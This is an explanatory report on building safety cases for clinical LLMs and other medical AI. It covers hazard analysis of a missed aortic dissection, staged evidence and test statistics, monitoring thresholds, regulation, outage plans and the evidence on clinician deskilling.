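A safety claim can be tested only if it specifies the users, patients, place, software version and alternative to using the software, so "the LLM is safe" is too vague. In an invented example, an emergency department sees 10,000 adults with chest pain a year. Doctors type in their findings, and the LLM lists possible causes and next tests. The hospital claims that doctors who use version 3 of the software in this department do not miss dangerous causes of chest pain more often than they would without it, and do not harm more patients through needless tests.

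The argument divides this claim into smaller ones that evidence can support:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The LLM seldom omits a dangerous cause | Its lists for past patients whose final diagnosis is known |
| Doctors often notice when it does | Simulated cases with a dangerous cause removed from the list |
| The lists lead to few needless scans | Scan rates with and without the LLM |
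| The advice is about equally good for all patient groups | Paired-case tests and error rates by group |
| Staff would notice if any of this changed | Monitoring, with thresholds for pausing use |

Setting the argument out like this lets a critic look for missing rows. (This table has none for outages, which a complete case would need.)

*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes a safety case as a document that the developers write. This is too narrow for shared care, because a developer can supply the evidence for the first row, but the second row depends on the hospital's own doctors. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* similarly notes that methods that assure only the AI function do not fully address how clinicians and AI interact. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates empirical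 evidence, such as user studies, from comparative evidence, such as benchmark results. Even a high benchmark score can support only the first row.

### One hazard: a missed aortic dissection

Aortic dissection is a tear in the inner wall of the aorta, the main artery from the heart. Blood forces the layers of the wall apart, and the patient can die within hours. It can feel like a heart attack, but the blood thinners that doctors give for a heart attack can make a dissection worse. A CT scan with contrast dye usually shows the tear.

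A hazard analysis is a search for the ways an arrangement could harm patients. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) begins its hazard analysis by defining four clinical hazards for an AI system that recommends sepsis treatment. In a common technique, the hazard and operability analysis, reviewers consider what would happen if each step of a process were missed, late or wrong. For example, the chest pain LLM could leave dissection off its list, and the doctor could accept the list.

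This could happen for several reasons. The doctor may not have asked whether the pain spread to the back, or may have described the case in a way that steered the LLM towards reflux. The LLM may show only the five most common causes, and the doctor may then treat the list as complete. AHRQ discusses this risk as functional fixedness, in which clinicians may be less likely to consider rarer diagnoses after an AI system suggests a plausible one.

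The hospital adds three controls:

| Control | Cause it addresses | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The software first asks whether the pain began suddenly, whether it reaches the back and whether blood pressure differs between the arms | Missing facts | An audit comparing the answers with nurses' separate notes |
| A fixed rule adds dissection to the list after any "yes" | The LLM's omission | A software test of all eight combinations of answers |
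| The doctor writes a list before seeing the LLM's | Treating the LLM's list as complete | Simulated cases with dissection removed from the LLM's list |

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 patients each year have a dissection and the LLM omits it for 2 of them. The rule restores it in 75% of omissions, so it would still be missing for 0.5 patients a year. In the simulation, doctors thought of dissection themselves in 40% of cases. If they did as well in the department, 0.3 patients a year would still get the wrong care, or about one every three years.

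That estimate is too optimistic, because the controls tend to fail together. The rule fails mainly when nobody has recorded a typical sign, and then the doctor has little evidence of dissection either. If doctors think of dissection in only 10% of those cases, 0.45 patients a year would still be missed, or about one every two years. The simulated cases had full histories, so the 40% doesn't apply to the patients who most need the doctor to think of it.

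The rule creates a hazard of its own. If 1,000 patients a year answer "yes" to at least one question and half of them get a scan they would not otherwise have had, the department does 500 extra scans to find at most 1.5 extra dissections. Each scan exposes the patient to radiation and lengthens the queue for others, including those with strokes. The hospital might decide to require two "yes" answers, and would then have to recalculate how many extra dissections the rule would find.

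The 0.45 also leaves out patients whose doctor dismissed a dissection that was on the list. The hospital has to add those patients, compare the total with what doctors miss unaided, and have a named senior person accept or refuse the remaining risk in writing.

If the safety case says "a doctor reviews every list" but leaves out the number, its conclusion could be badly wrong. *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* warns that inadequately defined evidence leads to false conclusions. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, an American hospital group, says that 75% of physicians in simulations missed an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient. Checking a message is a different task from diagnosing chest pain, but the figure is a good reason to measure doctors' review before relying on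 it.

### Stages of evidence

The hospital can collect the evidence in stages that expose patients to risk gradually:

| Stage | What it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|
| The LLM alone, on past cases | How often it omits a dangerous cause |
| Silent running on live data | Whether it copes with current patients and with late, missing or mistyped data |
| Simulation with clinicians | Whether doctors notice its errors, and how long they take |
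| Small supervised use | What doctors do with it on a real shift |
| Randomised trial | Whether it changes what happens to patients |
| Monitoring | Rare harms and later changes |

During silent running, the LLM produces a list for every patient but nobody sees it. This is also the hospital's best chance to measure how often its doctors err without the LLM on the same patients, because it can't measure this once they start reading the lists. Three months would usually be too short. If doctors miss two dangerous causes a month, the hospital would expect to count about six misses in that time, but a count of six is compatible with a true average from about 0.7 to 4.4 a month.

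Simulation shows what doctors do when the list is wrong, without putting patients at risk. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, starts with a hazard analysis, turns the hazards into safety requirements for the clinical system, and refines these into requirements for the AI and its user interface. The researchers planned to test the system away from live ambulance operations and measure time to recognition, time to action and the users' workload. A correct chest pain list that takes two minutes to read could do badly on such measures even if the LLM had passed every test on its own.

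In small supervised use, a few doctors use the LLM while treating real patients, and someone watches closely enough to step in. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for this early clinical stage, recommends that researchers report who the users were, how they used the system, what errors occurred and how accurate the AI was. The hospital might discover, for example, that doctors consult the LLM only after deciding what to do. A simulation in which doctors were told to use the LLM would hide this. The hospital would learn almost nothing about dissection, because if one patient in 1,000 has a dissection, there is an 82% chance that a group of 200 patients includes no cases.

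Better decisions on paper don't necessarily benefit patients, as the Kenyan trial of AI Consult showed. A randomised trial can show whether patients benefit, but even one with 10,000 chest pain patients would include only about ten with dissection, about five in each group.

Few hospitals can run a trial for every product. A hospital could rely on a trial from elsewhere if the software version, patients and doctors' experience are similar to its own, but it should still do its own silent running and simulation. It may also have to repeat a stage. For example, if doctors overlook the end of the list in the simulation and the developer redesigns the screen, the hospital has to repeat the simulation because the earlier results came from the old screen.

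### What 300 cases without a failure can rule out

If an LLM fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, a test of 300 cases would show no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So after 300 cases without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit.

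| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

In a department with 10,000 chest pain patients a year, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a year. One failure among the 300 cases would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that a test of 300 cases will include no affected patients.

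Only cases in which the failure could happen count towards the total. To support a claim that the LLM seldom omits dissection, the hospital needs cases of dissection, and at ten a year it would take 30 years to collect 300. The hospital can pool archived cases with other hospitals or ask doctors to write new ones, though written cases tend to be clearer than real ones.

Each patient group needs its own count. If 30 of the 300 dissections were in women under 50 and the LLM listed every one, its failure rate in that group could still be as high as 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% in each of five groups would take 1,500 cases.

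The cases also have to be independent. Running 30 cases ten times each does not give 300 independent cases, and neither does asking 20 doctors to judge 15 cases each, because one careless doctor affects 15 results. If the LLM fails one case and the developer fixes that fault, the hospital needs new cases to show that the fix works more generally, because a perfect score on the same 300 would partly reflect the LLM's adjustment to those cases.

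### Monitoring doctors and the LLM in use

Monitoring can reveal harms too rare for the earlier stages, but someone has to act on the results. Each measure therefore needs a threshold for pausing use and a named owner who can order the pause without asking permission. For the chest pain LLM, the plan might be:

| Measure | Pause use if | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes: dangerous causes missed, found by following patients for 30 days | There are five or more in a month | Head of the emergency department |
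| Reliance: share of the LLM's omissions that doctors notice in quarterly seeded-error cases | It falls below 30% | Training lead |
| Subgroup errors: the LLM's omissions by age, sex and ethnicity | A group's rate is clearly above twice the average (pause for that group) | Quality analyst |
| Model changes | A version appears that the hospital has not tested | Head of clinical software |
| Incident reports | The advice may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Patient safety manager |

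A higher alarm threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real increase in misses. If doctors with the LLM normally miss two dangerous causes a month, a threshold of five misses in a month would cause a false alarm about once every 19 months. If the true rate doubled to four, the hospital would take about 2.7 months on average to detect it. A threshold of six would cause a false alarm about once every five years, but detecting the doubling would take about 4.7 months on average, and about four more patients would come to harm in the meantime. Waiting 30 days to learn each patient's outcome adds a month to either detection time.

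Incident reports arrive sooner, but they depend on staff suspecting the AI. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its safety reporting system so staff can record that an algorithm was involved. Clinical reviewers who understand AI then help investigate. At an event covered by Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani called a similar mechanism at MedStar a "weak solution", because staff may blame something else. A doctor who misses a dissection after reading an incomplete list will probably report a missed diagnosis without mentioning the list. The hospital could instead check the LLM's log after every serious missed diagnosis, even if no one suspects the LLM. The log would have to store the software version, what the doctor typed and the list the doctor saw.

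Gradual decline may produce no incident that looks unusual. Yang, Liu and Liu argue in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) that reporting triggered by incidents is poorly suited to detecting it. If the share of dissections the LLM omits rose from 20% to 30%, this department would see one more omission a year. Running a fixed set of test cases every month could detect the increase much sooner if the LLM itself has changed. If the patients have changed, the hospital also has to update the test cases. MedStar is working towards recurring tests of its AI tools.

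### When the model changes

A hospital may receive a new version of an AI system soon after testing the previous one. The FDA allows manufacturers of AI medical devices to get advance authorisation for planned changes through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely impact.

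The previous edition of the FDA guidance, which has the same three parts, sets out the tests in detail. Manufacturers should keep test data away from the people developing the model, and compare each new version with both the original and the last modified version. The comparison with the original catches small losses that add up. If a manufacturer accepts any version that is at most one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could each pass and together lower performance by five points. A manufacturer that can't resolve a failed test records the failure and does not release the change.

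The plan should also cover how the manufacturer will inform users and, where appropriate, update their training. But the tests mainly compare versions of the device, and a version that does better alone may still do worse with doctors. Suppose doctors have learned to think of dissection themselves because version 3 often omits it. Version 4 lists dissection reliably but more often omits pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Version 4 might make fewer errors overall, but the doctors would still be checking for a missed dissection rather than a missed embolism. A hospital should therefore repeat at least a short simulation with its doctors before a major update.

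Yang and colleagues add that these plans suit planned, bounded changes better than unexpected shifts in the behaviour of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most medical LLMs depend. A supplier can't describe in advance a change it doesn't intend. The hospital's contract can at least require the supplier to keep the tested version available until the hospital has tested the next one.

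### What current rules ask for

Three sets of rules and guidance deal with different parts of this work:

| | Who it applies to | What it asks about clinicians' use | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS clinical safety standards | Manufacturers and care organisations in England | Care organisations manage the clinical risks of using the software | Under review |
| FDA change-control plans | Manufacturers of AI medical devices | Notices and training for users, monitoring in real use | Current edition dates from August 2025 |
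| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | American healthcare organisations, voluntarily | Local validation, monitoring and safety reporting | Certification and playbooks added |

The NHS standards come closest to covering the clinician and the AI together. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer, while DCB0160 requires hospitals and other care organisations to assess and manage the risks of deploying and using the software. The NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service explains that manufacturers that already follow ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, must still meet DCB0129 where it applies.

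The current versions date from 2018, and health bodies only have to "have regard to" them. Changes in the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to be mandatory for both health bodies and IT suppliers. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, where participants supported mandatory standards but found gaps on AI and on monitoring after deployment, and thought the checks on compliance were insufficient. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

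A separate NHS form for assessing digital products became shorter in April 2026. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's clinical safety officer no longer has to take NHS Digital's training. This saves suppliers some effort but makes the officer's title weaker evidence of competence, so hospitals should ask what training the officer has had.

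In the United States, the chest pain LLM would probably count as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists as an example of a device software that uses findings from electrocardiogram reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The FDA treats it as a device partly because it supports time-critical decisions, which leave clinicians too little time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it says increases when action is urgent. It adds that developers seeking exemption from the device rules may sometimes need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the software's advice independently.

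The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. The guidance is not binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. It covers safety event reporting and the assessment of risk and bias, among other things, and ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* also lists local validation and monitoring.

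In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this guidance. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification's standards include monitoring safety and effectiveness, reducing bias, and training. CHAI's playbooks, developed with more than 100 healthcare organisations, cover the management of AI from purchase to retirement under eight headings, such as risk assessments and third-party suppliers. But the certification covers a hospital's governance. It does not evaluate individual AI products or their appropriate uses, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out. A hospital could therefore use its certificate as evidence that it has a process for checking its chest pain LLM, but it would need other evidence that doctors notice when the LLM omits a dissection.

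### Whether safety cases become paperwork

People who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe, and a long document can make a weak argument look thorough. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by the assumption that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. A hospital could easily make the same assumption about an LLM that has run for a year without a reported incident.

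Documentation also takes staff time. Yang and colleagues list excessive documentation and unequal compliance burdens among the limitations of their governance framework. A large teaching hospital may have a safety team, but in a small clinic the same person may have to write the case, approve it and see patients.

The Health Foundation, a British charity quoted in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, replies that writing a safety case exposes hidden assumptions and makes the argument easier to challenge. The dissection example supports this to some extent. To write the case, someone has to state how many omissions the doctor will notice, and on which patients, rather than rely on the reassuring phrase "a doctor reviews the list." But writing an assumption down doesn't help if nobody questions it, and the NHS focus groups' complaint about weak compliance checks suggests that assumptions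 may often go unquestioned.

To encourage challenges to the draft safety case, a hospital can give it to a doctor who had no part in buying or testing the LLM and ask for the most likely way the LLM could kill a patient. The hospital can also state, next to each claim, what test result would make it withdraw that claim. If the case assumes that doctors notice 40% of omissions and the next quarterly test finds that they notice only 20%, the head of the emergency department has to add a control, limit the LLM's use or stop using it.

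The length of the safety case should depend on the risk. The NHS focus groups widely supported a tiered approach, similar to the classes used for medical devices. A tool that finds guidelines for a doctor to read might need only two pages and an annual check, which would leave the hospital more time to examine an LLM that advises on which patients with chest pain can go home.

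## Keeping care safe when the AI fails or clinicians lose skills

A safety case can show that an AI system rarely fails, but the hospital still needs a plan for when it does. In the emergency department that uses an LLM for chest pain, the software might stop working on a Saturday night, when the only doctor on duty has relied on it since medical school. Her patients' safety would then depend on how well the department can work without it.

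Resilience is the ability to keep care safe when a part fails or conditions change. Safety researchers, notably Erik Hollnagel, divide it into four abilities: to anticipate, monitor, respond and learn. A department that uses an LLM anticipates by working out which decisions depend on it. The department monitors by checking whether the LLM's advice has stopped or changed. It responds by switching to a backup, such as a paper checklist and a second doctor on call, and learns by improving the plan after each failure.

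An accurate LLM usually gives the right answer, and a robust one still does so when a doctor misspells a symptom or leaves out a test result. Both properties make failures rarer, but a department's resilience depends on whether its doctors can manage safely without the LLM, however good the LLM is. If nobody there can assess chest pain without it, the department is fragile.

### Four kinds of failure

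The times in this table are rough estimates for the chest pain LLM:

| Failure | Who would notice | How soon | Care that can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible outage | Anyone using the software | Minutes | Doctors with a checklist, working more slowly |
| Silent decline in accuracy | An analyst who compares the advice with patients' outcomes | Months, or never if nobody compares them | Doctors without the LLM, once someone finds the decline |
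| Supplier's update that changes behaviour | Staff who rerun a fixed set of test cases | The same day with testing, possibly months without it | The previous version, if the supplier still offers it |
| One error repeated across many hospitals | Whoever collects reports from all of them | Weeks with shared reports, possibly years without them | Doctors, or software built on a different model |

An outage is the easiest failure to notice, but it can affect every patient at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, and some hospitals postponed non-urgent care. Any clinical AI system running on those computers would have stopped too. But clinicians may not notice when a background checker stops working, unless it normally shows something like Penda's green tick, which would then be missing.

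A loss of accuracy is much harder to see. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it identified only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. That works out to about 22 correct alerts, 160 false alerts and 44 missed sepsis cases per 1,000 stays. Nurses would soon notice the false alerts, but staff who see one patient at a time can't easily tell how many cases the model misses.

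Researchers in that case measured poor accuracy, not a decline in accuracy, but ward staff would find a decline in sensitivity just as hard to notice. A decline is easier to notice when it produces extra alarms. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts after the COVID-19 pandemic changed its mix of patients and caused false alarms.

A supplier's update can improve an AI system overall and still change its advice on one question. In Omar and colleagues' paired-case tests, for example, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for several LGBTQIA+ groups far more often than GPT-4o had. A doctor would probably miss this kind of change, because each recommendation may look plausible for the individual patient. The tests involved no patients, so they don't document a clinical failure.

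Hospitals that use the same model are exposed to the same errors. Suppose the chest pain LLM gives dangerous advice to one patient in 10,000. A department with 10,000 such patients a year would see about one case a year and probably blame the doctor. Across 200 similar departments using the LLM, there would be about four cases a week. Anyone who received all the reports, with the software version on each, could see a pattern within weeks.

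The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined is a documented example of a shared error. According to industry estimates that Sánchez cites, American health systems apply tools of this class to about 200 million people a year. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with illness in 49,618 patients at one academic hospital. Until then, a patient who sought a second opinion at another hospital could have met the same bias there. A backup from another company would protect against shared errors only if it used a different underlying model, and against outages only if it ran on different servers.

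### Whether endoscopists became worse without AI

In most of these failures, the backup is clinicians working without AI. If regular use of AI has weakened their ability to do so (deskilling), this backup is weaker than the hospital expects.

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

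*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

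This was an observational study of past records, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the period before AI was introduced and 1,382 in the period after, counting those done with and without AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

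Regression to the mean may also explain the fall, because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's fall could be due to chance. Much of the overall fall therefore came from a few people whose initial rates were unusually high.

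Detection with AI was also suspiciously low. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by a relative 20% or so. If the Polish patients and workload had stayed the same and only unaided skill had declined, colonoscopies with AI should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients. They found them in 25.3%, less than the unaided rate before AI. This suggests that patients or working conditions had changed, although the same pattern could appear if endoscopists had become less careful both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made endoscopists worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison.

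A prospective Norwegian trial gives a more reassuring answer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones:

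| | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, after exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń: 19 experienced endoscopists, AI still in use on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen: 6 experienced endoscopists, AI removed | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen: 7 less experienced endoscopists, AI removed | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone, since the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. The choice of measure may matter too. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, so the missed growths may have been mostly small ones, some of which the Norwegian measure would not count. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegians while they were using it, so they may have had little reason to depend on it. The result for this group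 is also compatible with a fall of about five points.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, likewise found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its rooms. But the doctors may have improved with experience during that time, which could hide some deskilling. The patients examined with and without AI may also have differed. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledge that more invasive cancers were found without AI (31, against 16 with it) and attribute this to unmeasured differences between the groups. They say the studies of deskilling vary too much to support a firm conclusion.

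Deskilling in colonoscopy is a reasonable worry, but the six-point fall is a poor estimate of its size. Endoscopists in the Polish study still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and that much practice makes it less likely that they lost the skill within three months. If AI did cause the fall, reduced attention seems a more likely explanation than lost ability. A hospital could test this by switching the AI off for a month, because attention should recover within days while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

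### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A doctor who learned to assess chest pain unaided and then relied on an LLM for ten years may need only some practice to recover the skill. A doctor who has always had the LLM may never have learned to think of aortic dissection without a prompt, and so may have no such skill to recover. Ong, Merle and colleagues call this "never-skilling" in *Flight rules for clinical AI*. A before-and-after comparison can't detect it, because the doctor has no earlier unaided performance to measure against. Researchers have to compare the unaided performance of doctors trained with AI and doctors trained without it.

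*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new endoscopists, three of whom had trained with AI. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies each performed without AI after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. The AI's frequent alerts may have taught them to look more carefully.

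This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients suggest, because the comparison is effectively between three endoscopists and three others. If endoscopists' rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is a guess, the margin of error for the difference is about 8 points. The researchers also did not assign the training at random.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, a randomised study, found that training with AI did not significantly change students' ability to find tooth decay on X-rays unaided. But the training was short, and the students had already completed a course in reading X-rays. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the less experienced endoscopists' detection of polyps from 31.9% to 39.5% while it was on, but there was no clear lasting gain. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the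 AI was removed, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

None of this shows that AI stops trainees from learning, but these tools mark a spot on an image that the trainee must still look at and judge. An LLM can supply the whole list of possible diagnoses, so a trainee who always reads the list first gets no practice producing one. Ong and colleagues cite experimental evidence from outside medicine that people learn less deeply from LLMs than from searching the web themselves. They suggest restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they reach basic competence. A less drastic rule would let trainees use the LLM only after writing down their own answer.

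### What medicine can borrow from aviation

Airlines faced this problem before medicine did. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic system to control the plane's speed without realising they had set it up wrongly, and the plane crashed in San Francisco. Ong and colleagues, whose group includes members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, describe a cycle in which automation weakens pilots' skills, which creates a need for more automation. They recommend several countermeasures for medicine.

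Scenario training puts clinicians in a simulation where the AI fails and they have to notice and take over. Pilots in the European Union must spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Medicine has some drills for rare emergencies, such as drills for eye surgeons on losing the gel inside the eye during an operation, but hospitals often run them irregularly. Ong and colleagues also propose unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI to test whether staff can manage without it.

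Benchmarking means regularly testing clinicians' unaided performance. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already does this with its image graders. In colonoscopy, it would be hard to do from routine work alone because it would take so many procedures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and 820 from after it. Testing endoscopists on recorded examinations with known adenomas could detect a decline much sooner, although it would test recognition and not camera handling.

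The third proposal is a minimum amount of practice without AI, similar to the manual flying that airlines encourage on quiet routine flights. This practice can leave disease undetected in some patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If an endoscopist does 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI for practice, adenomas will be detected in about eight fewer patients. If outages affect 10 of every 1,000 colonoscopies and practice prevents a six-point fall in the unaided detection rate, adenomas will be detected in less than one additional patient during those outages. The benefit is greater if practice also makes endoscopists more alert when they use AI, because they have to find what it misses. For still images, clinicians can avoid most of the missed findings by reading each image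 unaided before looking at the AI's result.

The examples of eye-image graders and eye surgeons show that regular tests and drills are feasible in medicine, but not that they prevent deskilling from AI. Endoscopists in the Polish and Japanese studies alternated between working with and without AI, and their results differed. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided practice. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

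### An outage drill for breast screening

Suppose that a service screens 1,000 women a week and, as in the MASAI trial, uses AI so that one radiologist reads most mammograms. With MASAI's 44.2% cut in readings, the service needs 1,116 readings a week. If an AI outage forces it to return to double reading, it needs 2,000. The extra 884 readings would take radiologists about 22 hours at 40 readings an hour. With 8 hours of overtime, the service can do 1,436 readings, leaving it 564 short.

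When the AI fails, staff can't make up for its loss just by having one radiologist read each mammogram. The single reader in the MASAI trial could see the AI's score and marks, and the trial did not test one reader without them. On the first day of the failure, the service should therefore stop sending all-clear letters to women whose mammograms have been read by only one radiologist without the AI.

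It should then set the order of the queue. Mammograms that the AI had already given its highest risk score come first. Next are those from women with a high inherited risk or a newly reported lump, who may also need an urgent clinic appointment. The rest follow in date order. One radiologist first reads each mammogram, so that women with obvious signs of cancer can have further tests without waiting for the backlog to clear. Second readings follow in the same order.

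If the AI returns within a day or two, the service can run the waiting mammograms through it and go back to its usual rule. The first reader should look again at any image on which the AI marks something new. If the outage continues, the service has to choose between two options each week:

| | Two readings for everyone, fewer women screened | All women screened, some with one unaided reading |
|---|---|---|
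| Women with a final result | 718 | 1,000 |
| Women affected | 282 postponed | 564 with only one reading |
| Cancers affected | About 1.4 found later | About 0.3 missed |

The last row uses the 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women that double reading found in MASAI, as reported by Sánchez, and assumes that a single reader would miss one in ten of them. If a missed cancer stays hidden for two years, until the next screening, postponing causes less total delay as long as the postponed women wait less than about 21 weeks. If symptoms reveal missed cancers after a year on average, the limit is about 10 weeks. By this crude measure, which treats every week of delay as equally harmful, postponing is better in any outage likely to last only a few weeks.

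The service could start postponing routine invitations after the first week, when 564 women would be waiting for a second reading. If it then screened 600 women a week, the radiologists would have 236 readings a week to spare and would clear the backlog in two to three weeks. At 718 women a week, screening would take all their time and the backlog would never clear. Women who already need further tests should keep their appointments.

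To rehearse this, the manager can choose 200 mammograms on an ordinary day and hide the AI's results while the software keeps running. The radiologists then have to do 400 readings instead of about 223. The manager records how long the readings take, whether staff put the queue in the right order and whether they know who can postpone invitations. Before any letters go out, the radiologists see the AI's results and recheck every disagreement, so the rehearsal only delays the women's results.

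The drill can test the staffing plan. If the radiologists finish only 300 of the 400 readings in the time the plan allows, the service needs more overtime or has to start postponing invitations sooner. With about one cancer among 200 women, the drill includes too few cancers to measure how well the radiologists detect them unaided. They need a separate test on old mammograms for that, and even 100 mammograms with known cancers would give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.
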